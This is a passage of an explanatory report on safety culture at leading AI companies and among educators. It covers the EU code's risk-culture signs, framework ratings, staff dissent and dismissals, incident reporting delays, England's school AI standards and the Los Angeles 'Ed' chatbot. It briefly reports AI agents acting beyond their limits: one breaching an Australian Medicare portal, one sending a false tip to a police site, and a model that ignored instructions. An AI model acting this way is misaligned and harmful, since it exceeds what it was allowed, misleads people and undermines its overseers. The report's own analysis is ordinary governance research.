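The best-supported finding is that launch dates, unsuitable targets, unclear roles and too little authority make it harder to get a warning heard by someone senior enough to respond, and to get the organisation to act on it. Interviewers working at different times and with different companies heard about these same obstacles. Deng and colleagues also report limited training and uneven support from organisations. But most of the testimony comes from people who promote responsible AI. Only four of the 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked in machine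 learning without that focus. Interviewers also rarely heard from the managers who turned down warnings, some of which may have been mistaken.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Many developers say they care, and some use their own time to look for risks, but a formal requirement seems to direct their attention more reliably than concern does. The coding sessions are the main evidence of whether developers notice risks in practice, rather than what they say they do, and they suggest that a developer can understand a danger and still not look for it. The studies of psychological safety cover reporting, but rely mostly on questionnaires. There is little evidence on whether organisations learn, apart from accounts of reorganisations that dispersed staff knowledge.

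Almost none of these researchers measured how early anyone found a risk, so they cannot confirm that care or collective ownership leads to earlier discovery. Software companies could begin to check this with records they already have. Version-control software stores the date of each code change, and a fault tracker stores the date of each fault report. The gap between the two dates shows how long a fault went unreported, and a company could compare that gap between teams that kept their systems and teams that inherited them. The comparison would cover only faults that someone found and traced to a particular change. It would miss many of the harms that the Finnish developers did not think to look for, because a system that causes harm while working as designed has no fault to record.

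## Evidence from the leading AI companies

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish long policies on how they manage risk, and some of their staff criticise them in public. Outsiders can compare both with a list of signs in the EU's code of practice. Besides dividing up responsibility for risks, the code commits the companies that sign it to promote "a healthy risk culture". In Measure 8.3, the European Commission's text gives seven examples of what that looks like:

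1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff. (A safety framework is a company's policy for finding and controlling the most serious risks.)
2. Staff can discuss decisions about risk openly and challenge them.
3. People who assess risks have the independence and incentives to judge them without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
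5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
6. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for instance on its website.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These are only examples, so a company can comply without showing all seven. Outsiders can also check some more easily than others. For example, anyone can look for a policy on a website, but only people inside the company know whether anyone answered a report.

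### Two sets of marks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% for a practice it does not mention, 10% for one it only acknowledges, and 75% or more for one it thoroughly commits to. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

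The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% average 34%, the highest overall score. The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap comes from companies not adopting commitments a competitor has already made. Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural in a young industry.

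Three of the criteria concern culture. On tone from the top, Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10%. On everyday risk culture, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. The chipmaker NVIDIA did best, with 75%, for building risk awareness into engineers' daily work and holding regular safety drills. On speaking up, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework included a whistleblower policy but no commitment against retaliation. G42's score warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the researchers disclose.

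The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The governance and accountability area has four indicators: the company's legal structure, how openly it publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and whether staff can safely report concerns in practice. For the last indicator, the experts consider leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents.

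| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance part of that score | Overall index score, maximum 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) | Index grade for governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0.65 | F |

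The two ratings rank these companies in almost the same order, but the ratings are not independent of each other. Both rely heavily on what companies publish, and the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks.

xAI shows how far a document can differ from a company's conduct. Its framework promises to protect whistleblowers, which earned it 75% for speaking up. The institute's experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI had also committed to sharing the results of its tests, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which companies normally publish them. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrate those with good habits and thin paperwork. Their Anthropic score also applies to a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

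The index covers more than company documents, including lawsuits and the treatment of dissenters. But the institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and it concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue "hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". A company with excellent safety habits could also lose marks on two of the 37 indicators, which are whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

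### Leaders, critics and pay

Anthropic's leaders talk about danger more than most executives do. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's stock-market launch in November 2026, when its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture. The prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Talking this way makes caution respectable, but it doesn't show whether a new engineer knows what the framework requires. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the index's experts found that leaders' reassuring messages did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

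A better test of tone is whether leaders keep a promise once it becomes hard to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. It published long explanations for the change, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. One of the index's experts still thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Explaining a change is better than hiding it, but Anthropic's engineers can no longer call for a halt by pointing to a rule agreed in advance, and have to argue for one based partly on what competitors are doing.

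Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract on principle, after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Later, interviewers asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Whatever the merits of those red lines, a company has little chance of learning from a disaster if it cannot find out how its product contributed.

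OpenAI has the most developed formal arrangement for open challenge. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% as a check on management, because the leaders can decide without it. The institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, but it is unclear whether the officer owns the risk or challenges those who do. Measure 8.1 separates these two jobs. How often these people had objected, and how often they had prevailed, would be better evidence than their job descriptions.

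Informal challenge by staff seems to have had some effect. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports for the news site Axios that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the company's policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI, so staff may be overstating their influence. These decisions were about politics, and staff who can change a company's lobbying may still be unable to delay a model.

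Money affects which employees can object. Competition for talent has pushed pay packages for top researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi describes how scarcity gives these researchers leverage over their employers, and a junior tester has much less of it. Owning shares may also discourage caution, because shareholders have a reason to want the next launch to go ahead. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but its value later fell towards $1 trillion. To judge the third sign, an outsider would need to know whether the people who assess risks hold shares or earn bonuses for launches.

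Independence is easier to examine, and the frameworks do little to ensure it. Eight of the 12 companies' frameworks do not provide for an executive risk officer, and seven, including OpenAI's and Meta's, do not mention internal audit. Outside testers are not always fully independent either. The institute's experts found that developers pay some of them, including testers of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models.

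### What staff would say if nobody could identify them

Researchers surveyed workers at nearly every American nuclear plant, but neither rating of AI companies uses a comparable survey. Stelling and colleagues read only frameworks. The institute sent 35 questions to the companies in April 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. It did not send the questions to the companies' workers, and no one can tell from a company's description of its hotline whether its testers are afraid to use it.

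Two frameworks come a little closer to assessing safety culture. xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI, and NVIDIA interviews engineering teams about early warning signs. These steps could help a company notice dangers, but they don't cover whether engineers would feel safe reporting that a manager had ignored one.

If a company did publish a survey, one average for all its staff would not be enough. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 50 of whom test its models for dangerous abilities. If 95% of the others feel comfortable raising concerns but only 40% of the testers do, the company can truthfully report that 94% of its staff do. It should report the testers' answers separately, along with the share who replied. If a team is so small that its answers would identify people, an outside body could hold the results and publish only a judgement.

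Reporting channels are better documented. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff can report breaches of the company's framework anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to members of the board instead, so the accused person is not the only one authorised to receive them.

The index's experts found that the companies' policies are weaker on handling reports than on receiving them. They credited some companies with providing anonymous channels and covering dangers specific to AI, such as breaches of a safety framework and misleading statements to regulators. But even the best companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and on checking whether the system works. A worker can therefore know where to send a concern but not who will investigate it, how long that will take, or whether anyone will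 tell her the outcome.

To show that its reporting channel works, a company could publish each year how many reports it received, how many it investigated, how long it took to reply, and how many led to a change. The last figure is best read alongside the first, because a company that received three reports and acted on all of them would have a perfect record even if other staff were too frightened to report.

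### Promises not to retaliate

OpenAI is the main example of a company that changed its policy under pressure. In 2024, reporters revealed that it had used highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising a former employer. An open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff that year, often called the "right to warn" letter, also objected to broad confidentiality agreements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was by July 2025 the only assessed company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after those news reports.

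By June 2026, Anthropic had published one too. Google DeepMind and Meta had either described their policies to the institute or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The other five companies in the index had published none. Anthropic's 2025 framework was the only one of the 12 with a promise not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

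Some of the institute's experts judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated people in ways inconsistent with their own policies. They cited Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, an alleged firing at OpenAI, and Alibaba's retaliation against someone who reported a sexual assault. Not all of these cases concern AI safety, but they still matter to a tester deciding whether to speak up, because she can see how her company treated people who complained before. The experts knew of no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but this is hard to interpret because they had little information about how those companies treat complaints.

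On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI said the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company also described a pattern of misconduct.

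Others found the timing suspicious. At least two of the three dismissed employees reportedly worked on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended), and all three had been posting about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks. One wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that the company allowed him to say so. He lost his job less than three weeks later. Curi presents the dismissals as a signal that OpenAI will tolerate only limited dissent.

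OpenAI's explanation could be entirely true. A leak can endanger the public as well as the company, and criticising the company doesn't give an employee the right to disclose its secrets. But a company that wanted to punish critics could also search their records until it found a broken rule. To judge which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether it concerned a danger, and whether they had tried an approved route first. The most revealing fact would be how OpenAI had treated employees who broke the same rule but had never criticised the company.

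Measure 8.3 is little help here because its example of non-retaliation concerns information that reaches "competent authorities", and a private evaluation organisation probably isn't one. If the researchers gave an evaluator evidence of a serious risk, dismissing them might be consistent with the seventh sign as written and still discourage others from sharing such evidence.

### What public dissent can mean

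The dismissals followed months of open protest. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing the leading companies of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build ever more powerful models. Several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier", though Curi does not break the number down by company.

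Public criticism by staff may mean that these companies are unusually healthy, since Coxon's colleagues would hardly have supported him in public if they expected to be sacked for it. It may also mean that people went public because nobody inside would act. Both situations can produce the same headlines, and a company whose staff stay quiet may be worse than either.

A public protest by staff proves little by itself, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose three kinds of company are equally common. In an open company, staff feel safe enough to speak and managers respond to their concerns. In a blocked company, staff feel safe enough to speak but managers ignore them. In a frightened company, staff are afraid to speak. The chance of a public protest in a given year is 40% in an open company, 60% in a blocked one and 5% in a frightened one. After a protest, there is a 38% chance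 that the company is open, a 57% chance that it is blocked and a 5% chance that it is frightened. The protest almost rules out a frightened company but does little to distinguish an open company from a blocked one. If the year passes without a protest, the chance that the company is frightened rises from 33% to 49%.

A more specific fact can help distinguish open companies from blocked ones. Suppose that protesters had already reported the problem internally and received no answer in 10% of protests at open companies and 60% of those at blocked ones. Learning that this happened in a particular case would raise the odds that the company is blocked rather than open from 1.5:1 to 9:1. Journalists who cover a resignation could learn a lot by asking what the person had reported, to whom, and what the reply was.

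The strength of the evidence also depends on what the complaint is about. Coxon objected to the race towards more powerful AI, which is Anthropic's business. A company can lose people who think it should not be building its product even if its channels for reporting faults are excellent, so his departure is weak evidence that Anthropic's internal channels failed. It would be much stronger evidence if a tester published proof of a faulty safety test after managers had ignored two reports about it.

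If the colleagues who supported Coxon still have the same access and prospects a year later, that would suggest Anthropic tolerates dissent. Other employees will notice if those colleagues have ended up in minor roles, even if nobody was dismissed. At nuclear plants, a weaker questioning attitude was associated with more complaints to the regulator, so it is worth comparing how many concerns staff raise inside a company with how many they raise outside it. If internal reports fall while public protests increase, the company's internal reporting channel is probably not working.

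Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts. Resignations can create a competitor with a different culture, but the old company also loses the people most likely to object.

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision and wants companies to compete on safety. Five people are a small sample, and former employees may be unhappier than those who stayed. The concern is still plausible, because most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people worried about AI and so already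 had a motive to look for danger. A company that hires thousands of people cannot count on them all having that motive. It has to give them time and training to look for danger and channels to report it, which a small, motivated group could partly do without.

### Acting quickly and telling people late

The best evidence of a company's safety culture is what it does when it finds a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it judged unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. The process that broke down at Thiokol and Boeing worked in this case, because somebody tested the model, the result reached people with authority, and they stopped the launch.

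However, the decision was easier than some, because a model that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI therefore had some commercial reason to shelve it. It also had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, and released an updated version of it that same month. Shelving a model that customers loved and only the safety team feared would be stronger evidence of a safety culture.

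Testing before wider internal use is also weak. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use", by which time a model's own developers may have been relying on it for weeks. The institute concludes that this leaves the risks of internal use largely unassessed and recommends that OpenAI evaluate them before such use begins. However, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so it may look worse than companies that disclosed nothing about this.

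Published incident reports are also hard to interpret because, as with drug errors on hospital wards, a longer list may come from a more dangerous company or a more honest one. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That month, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. Publishing such cases at least lets competitors learn from them, but most of OpenAI's dated from May or June, months before competitors could read about them.

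Some of those affected also waited months to learn of incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but the police objected to not hearing about it for about two months.

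Each delay has two parts, the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. The EU's code limits only the second. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the European AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, a death within ten days, and serious harm to someone's health within 15. (These duties would not have required OpenAI to notify Australia.)

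Suppose one company notices a breach 3 days after it happens and reports it on day 20, missing the five-day deadline by 12 days. Another company notices a similar breach on day 80 and reports it on day 84. The second company has complied, even though it told the authorities 64 days later than the first. Because the deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of a breach, it doesn't reward companies for looking harder. Regulators should therefore ask for the dates of discovery and reporting as well as the date of the incident, which the code already requires.

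Outsiders may soon see more of this for themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Written terms like these could also specify in advance what employees may tell evaluators, which was part of the dispute over the three dismissals. The US Federal Trade Commission has also reportedly opened a broad investigation into safety practices at both companies.

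If the agreements allow it, evaluators inside a company could check for the signs that don't appear in documents. They could survey the testers anonymously and trace 20 randomly chosen internal reports from the day each was sent to the day somebody acted on it.

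## Educators who use AI and educators who train developers

Educators affect the safety of AI both as teachers who use AI products with children, and may notice when something goes wrong, and as lecturers who train the people who will build such products. Surveys suggest that far more teachers use AI than have learned what to do when it harms a pupil. Little is known about whether lecturers' ethics teaching changes how developers later work.

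### What a teacher can notice

Suppose a school gives its 13-year-olds a chatbot that helps with maths homework. The supplier can read every conversation but never meets the children. Their teacher knows which method of long division she taught last week, so she can tell when the chatbot wrongly marks it as a mistake. She may also notice that a boy who used to ask his friends for help now asks only the chatbot. But she isn't available when a pupil writes to it at three in the morning.

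| Problem | What the teacher may notice | What the supplier may notice | Who should hear first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong feedback | The chatbot rejects a method she taught | The same complaint from many schools | The supplier, through whoever manages the contract |
| Distress | A pupil has become withdrawn | Messages about self-harm, or sudden use at night | The school's safeguarding lead, who handles threats to pupils' welfare |
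| Dependence | A pupil can't start a problem alone | Long sessions and repeated requests for full answers | The teacher and the parents |
| Data leak | One pupil can see another's grades | Which companies and countries receive the data | The school's or district's data protection staff |

A report that a chatbot gave wrong feedback often has to pass through the most people. The teacher tells the colleague in charge of technology, the school tells the district, and the district, which signed the contract, tells the supplier. If the supplier built the chatbot on another company's model, it may then need that company's help. The teacher should save the exchange, because details get lost along the way and the chatbot may answer differently next time.

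Each school also sees only its own cases. If the chatbot makes the same mistake once in each of 300 schools, every one of them may dismiss it as a fluke. The district can find the pattern only if teachers report small faults they have already corrected for their own class. They are unlikely to do this if the form takes twenty minutes.

### More use than training

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 between June and August 2025. Its report, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), found that 85% had used AI during the previous school year, and that 23% said an AI system at their school had failed to work as described, treated students unfairly or damaged the community's trust.

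Teachers who used AI in seven to ten different ways were much more likely to report one of these problems (38%) than those who used it in two ways or fewer (10%). CDT presents this as a sign that risks rise with use, but heavy users also have more chances to encounter a problem. If one use carries a 10% chance of a problem, eight independent uses would carry a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8). The share of heavy users who reported a problem was lower than that, so each use need not be riskier for them. They may also be better at noticing AI's faults, or so used to them that they no longer count them as problems.

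Training has grown more slowly than use. According to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), only about half of the teachers CDT surveyed had received any training or information about AI from someone at their school. The education news site K-12 Dive reports a more worrying figure from the same survey, that 11% had learned how to respond if a student's use of AI might be harming the student's well-being. Yet 42% of students said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support. (Several students may have had the same friend in mind, so the share who did this themselves is probably lower.)

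The research organisation RAND surveyed school districts about AI training. Banerji (2025) reports that 48% had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier, and that nearly three-quarters would have done so by autumn 2025 if they followed their plans. In 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had provided training, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts, according to K-12 Dive. If that gap persists, staff in the poorest schools will be the least prepared to notice faults in AI products, and their schools will have the least money to check those products.

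More courses may not be enough, because some teachers don't want them. In an Education Week (2026) survey of 651 teachers, 37% were only slightly eager, or not eager at all, to learn about using AI in their teaching. Sceptical teachers might be good at spotting and reporting problems with AI, but only if their training covers what to look for and whom to tell, as well as how to plan lessons with a chatbot.

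Written rules are no more developed. Constantin (2026) reports findings from Stanford's AI Index in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*, and adds that half of schools have no policy. Figures on reporting channels are even scarcer. A useful survey would ask teachers whom they would tell about a faulty AI product, whether they had ever reported one, and whether anyone replied.

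### England's standards for AI products in schools

The British government has tried to build part of the reporting route into the products. The standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated in January 2026, apply to England and mainly address developers and suppliers.

Under the standards, a product for pupils should collect the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead during set-up and confirm them before anyone can use it. If a pupil mentions suicide, says that no one will help, or suddenly starts using the product at night, it should direct the pupil to human help and can alert the safeguarding lead. This makes one named person responsible for responding, which the seizure experiment suggests is safer than alerting all staff. Suppliers should also have a formal complaints procedure that explains how they escalate and resolve safety problems.

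Other standards address harms that develop slowly. A product should normally offer hints first and give a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should record, and report to teachers, how often pupils try to get it to do their thinking. To discourage emotional dependence, it should avoid flattery, characters that seem like people, and phrases such as "I think", unless a learning task such as language practice needs them. It should also have time limits that pupils cannot bypass.

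False alarms can make staff less attentive to automatic alerts. Suppose that 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in serious distress in a given month. The software flags nine of them, but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 pupils. The safeguarding lead receives 29 alerts, about two-thirds of them false. After a few months, she may start to skim them. A teacher who knows the children can help sort the alerts quickly, so the software doesn't replace her. But it may make her less watchful if she assumes it will flag every pupil in distress.

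The department wants reports that non-expert staff can understand and that don't overburden them, which may be hard to achieve with so much monitoring. It also provides safety training materials for all school and college staff (Department for Education, 2025; last updated May 2026). Neither the standards nor the training is evidence that pupils are safer. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly schools identify pupils in distress before and after adopting a product that meets the standards.

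### The "Ed" chatbot in Los Angeles

In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched Ed, a chatbot presented as an animated sun. Ed was supposed to answer questions from students and parents about things like grades and attendance. The district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, told a conference that Ed was "going to fall in love with you". The district had hired a small company, AllHere, to build it for about $6 million. Keierleber (2024) explains in *Whistleblower*, an investigation for the education news outlet The 74, that AllHere had mainly sold a text-messaging service for reducing absences.

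Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off that April. He says he warned its executives, and then the district, its independent inspector general and state education officials, that Ed was mishandling student data. He says Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, even when the question didn't require it, and shared it unnecessarily with other companies. Servers abroad processed seven of every eight requests. In response to the word "Hello", Ed produced a student's grades and progress towards graduation. Whiteley also told Keierleber (2024) that if a mother asked about one child's timetable, Ed processed data about all her children (*L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*).

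Whiteley had lost his job, so he had less to fear from speaking up and may have held a grudge, but he also gave reporters source code that showed the processing abroad. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), the conduct he described would have violated AllHere's contract. EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) reports that the district maintained it had closely reviewed Ed for compliance with privacy law.

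Whiteley says that none of the public bodies replied. The state education department, one of those he contacted, told reporters that it does not directly oversee schools' use of AI, so it had little power to help. He then went to the press. The 74 published his allegations on 1 July 2024, and the inspector general's investigators interviewed him the next day.

By then, the district had apparently switched Ed off. It said it had done so on 14 June, around the time AllHere announced that it had furloughed most of its staff, but in late June the district was still saying that the service would continue. It attributed the shutdown to the company's uncertain future and the loss of human oversight of the chatbot, so Whiteley's warning probably did not cause it. If AllHere had stayed solvent, Ed might have gone on handling data in the same way.

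The district had already paid AllHere $3 million when the company filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, and she pleaded not guilty. The charges concern money from investors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, so a trial may reveal little about what happened to the students' data.

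Carvalho promised that a task force of outside experts would find out what had gone wrong, and expected it to finish in about three months. Keierleber and Moore (2026) report in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* that no findings had appeared 19 months later. The inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 did not mention AllHere. In February 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office. He denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned in June.

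Teachers probably could not have prevented any of this by being more attentive, because they could not see which servers received the data and hardly any of them seem to have used Ed. Experts interviewed for *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) recommended involving several people in vetting suppliers and trying a product with a small group first. A small trial might have revealed the strange response to "Hello", but finding the foreign servers required a technical audit. The district could have created a fictitious student, asked Ed a few simple questions and recorded which data left its systems and where they went.

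In September 2026, the district blocked all generative AI on student devices. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved products after a course in digital citizenship. A committee will recommend new rules by the end of the school year, according to K-12 Dive. The LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026) reports that the block surprised parents as well as the board. The block stops students from using a chatbot like Ed on a school laptop, but many will still have AI on their phones, where teachers are less likely to notice a problem. Unless the district shares what it learned about AllHere, the committee will recommend rules without a proper account of the district's best-known failure.

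### Duties without power

A teacher cannot inspect a chatbot's code, choose its supplier or postpone an update, so asking her to share accountability for it may just create another person to blame. In the CDT survey, 24% of teachers said that a supplier had automatically added AI to a product they were already using. Even districts may have little choice. Yu (2026) reports in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* that Google announced in November 2026 that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. Teachers are also busy, and 71% of those CDT surveyed said that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether the work was the student's own.

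Duties should match the power of whoever holds them. A teacher can report a fault and stop using the product in her own lessons, so she should be responsible for doing that but not for the fault itself. The district can demand an audit or end the contract. The supplier can fix the product, and the English standards make it responsible for assuring schools that the whole product is safe, including parts made by companies further up the supply chain. The standards also give teachers a little control, such as letting them override a time limit if they record the reason.

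This works better for large districts than for small ones. Los Angeles could block every AI product on its devices, but a rural district with no security engineer can't audit a supplier and is too small a customer to make many demands. Whiteley asked how smaller districts would manage if the second-biggest district couldn't check its own products. Small districts could share the cost of audits, or a state could audit each product once and publish the result for everyone. Without some such arrangement, the objection is largely right about small districts.

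There is also no good evidence that care or collective ownership helps teachers find risks earlier. Teachers already care for their pupils as part of the job, but the surveys measure use, training and problems, not how long faults went unnoticed. A district could test the idea by giving a group of teachers in a random half of its schools an hour a month to review an AI product together. It could then compare how soon the two sets of schools reported faults that an auditor had independently found. If the reviewing schools were faster, the cause might be the extra time rather than the shared ownership, so a third set of schools could give the same hour to one teacher working alone.

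### Teaching ethics to future developers

Whiteley said that AllHere's senior executives did not understand how to protect data. Universities could teach developers this before companies hire them. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme puts ethics sessions, taught by philosophers, into ordinary computer science courses. Universities could instead offer a separate ethics course, but students may then come to think of ethics as unrelated to programming, and if the course is optional, the students who need it least may be the most likely to take it.

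An embedded session on machine learning could use the health-care model that treated spending as a measure of illness. Students would first build a model that accurately predicts patients' costs. The lecturer would then ask which patients the model misses, and give students data showing that equally ill patients have different costs. Each student would choose a better measure, defend it and explain what should lead the hospital to stop using the model. Students would practise finding harm in a system that works as designed, which the Finnish developers interviewed in 2019 had no method for doing.

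Evaluators of such teaching typically ask students before and after the course how much they care about ethics and how confident they feel about dealing with it. A rise in these scores is welcome, since someone who thinks ethics is irrelevant won't look for harm. But students know which answers their lecturer hopes for, and they can become more confident without becoming more skilled.

*Learning to Program Alongside AI* (Graßl, 2026) surveyed 84 German secondary school students aged 16 to 19 who attended software workshops in the summer of 2025. The students rated statements about ethics, such as whether AI systems need rigorous testing, and about their own habits, such as checking code for defects and using code they only partly understand. They showed strong ethical awareness, yet many said they put AI-generated code into their programs without understanding it thoroughly. Most also assigned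 much of the responsibility for AI practices to politicians and companies.

These students had volunteered for programming workshops, so they were probably keener than most, and the study did not evaluate an ethics course. They reported their own habits and were not observed, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so the admission about code is fairly credible. It also fits the sessions with professional developers, several of whom knew about security dangers and did not mention them to their AI assistants. Reading 200 lines of generated code may take a student an evening, which is far more effort than agreeing that somebody should test AI systems.

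Graßl recommends connecting ethics to concrete pieces of code. In a group project, for example, a lecturer could let students add AI-generated code only once two members of the group can explain it. This would make collective ownership a specific task, which the lecturer could check by asking either student about the code.

### Testing behaviour instead of attitudes

A better evaluation would measure what students do when nobody has mentioned ethics. A lecturer could teach an embedded session to one randomly chosen class and not to another. Three months later, in a different course, both classes would get an assignment with a hidden problem, such as a dataset that includes home addresses the program doesn't need. The evaluator would count how many students removed the addresses or asked about them.

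Such a test needs many students. Suppose that 8 of 40 students (20%) notice the problem in the ordinary class and 14 of 40 (35%) notice it in the class that had the session. If the session had no effect, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in eight. With 160 students in each group and the same percentages, it would arise less than once in 300 times. Several universities might therefore have to run the test together, using the same assignment.

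Even a clear result would apply only to students, who usually risk a few marks, rather than a job, by spending too long on a problem. At work, the ethics staff and engineers in the interviews often recognised a danger but lacked the authority to delay a launch. Safety training in other industries is also a reason for caution, because workers' knowledge correlated strongly with safe behaviour but only weakly with accidents.

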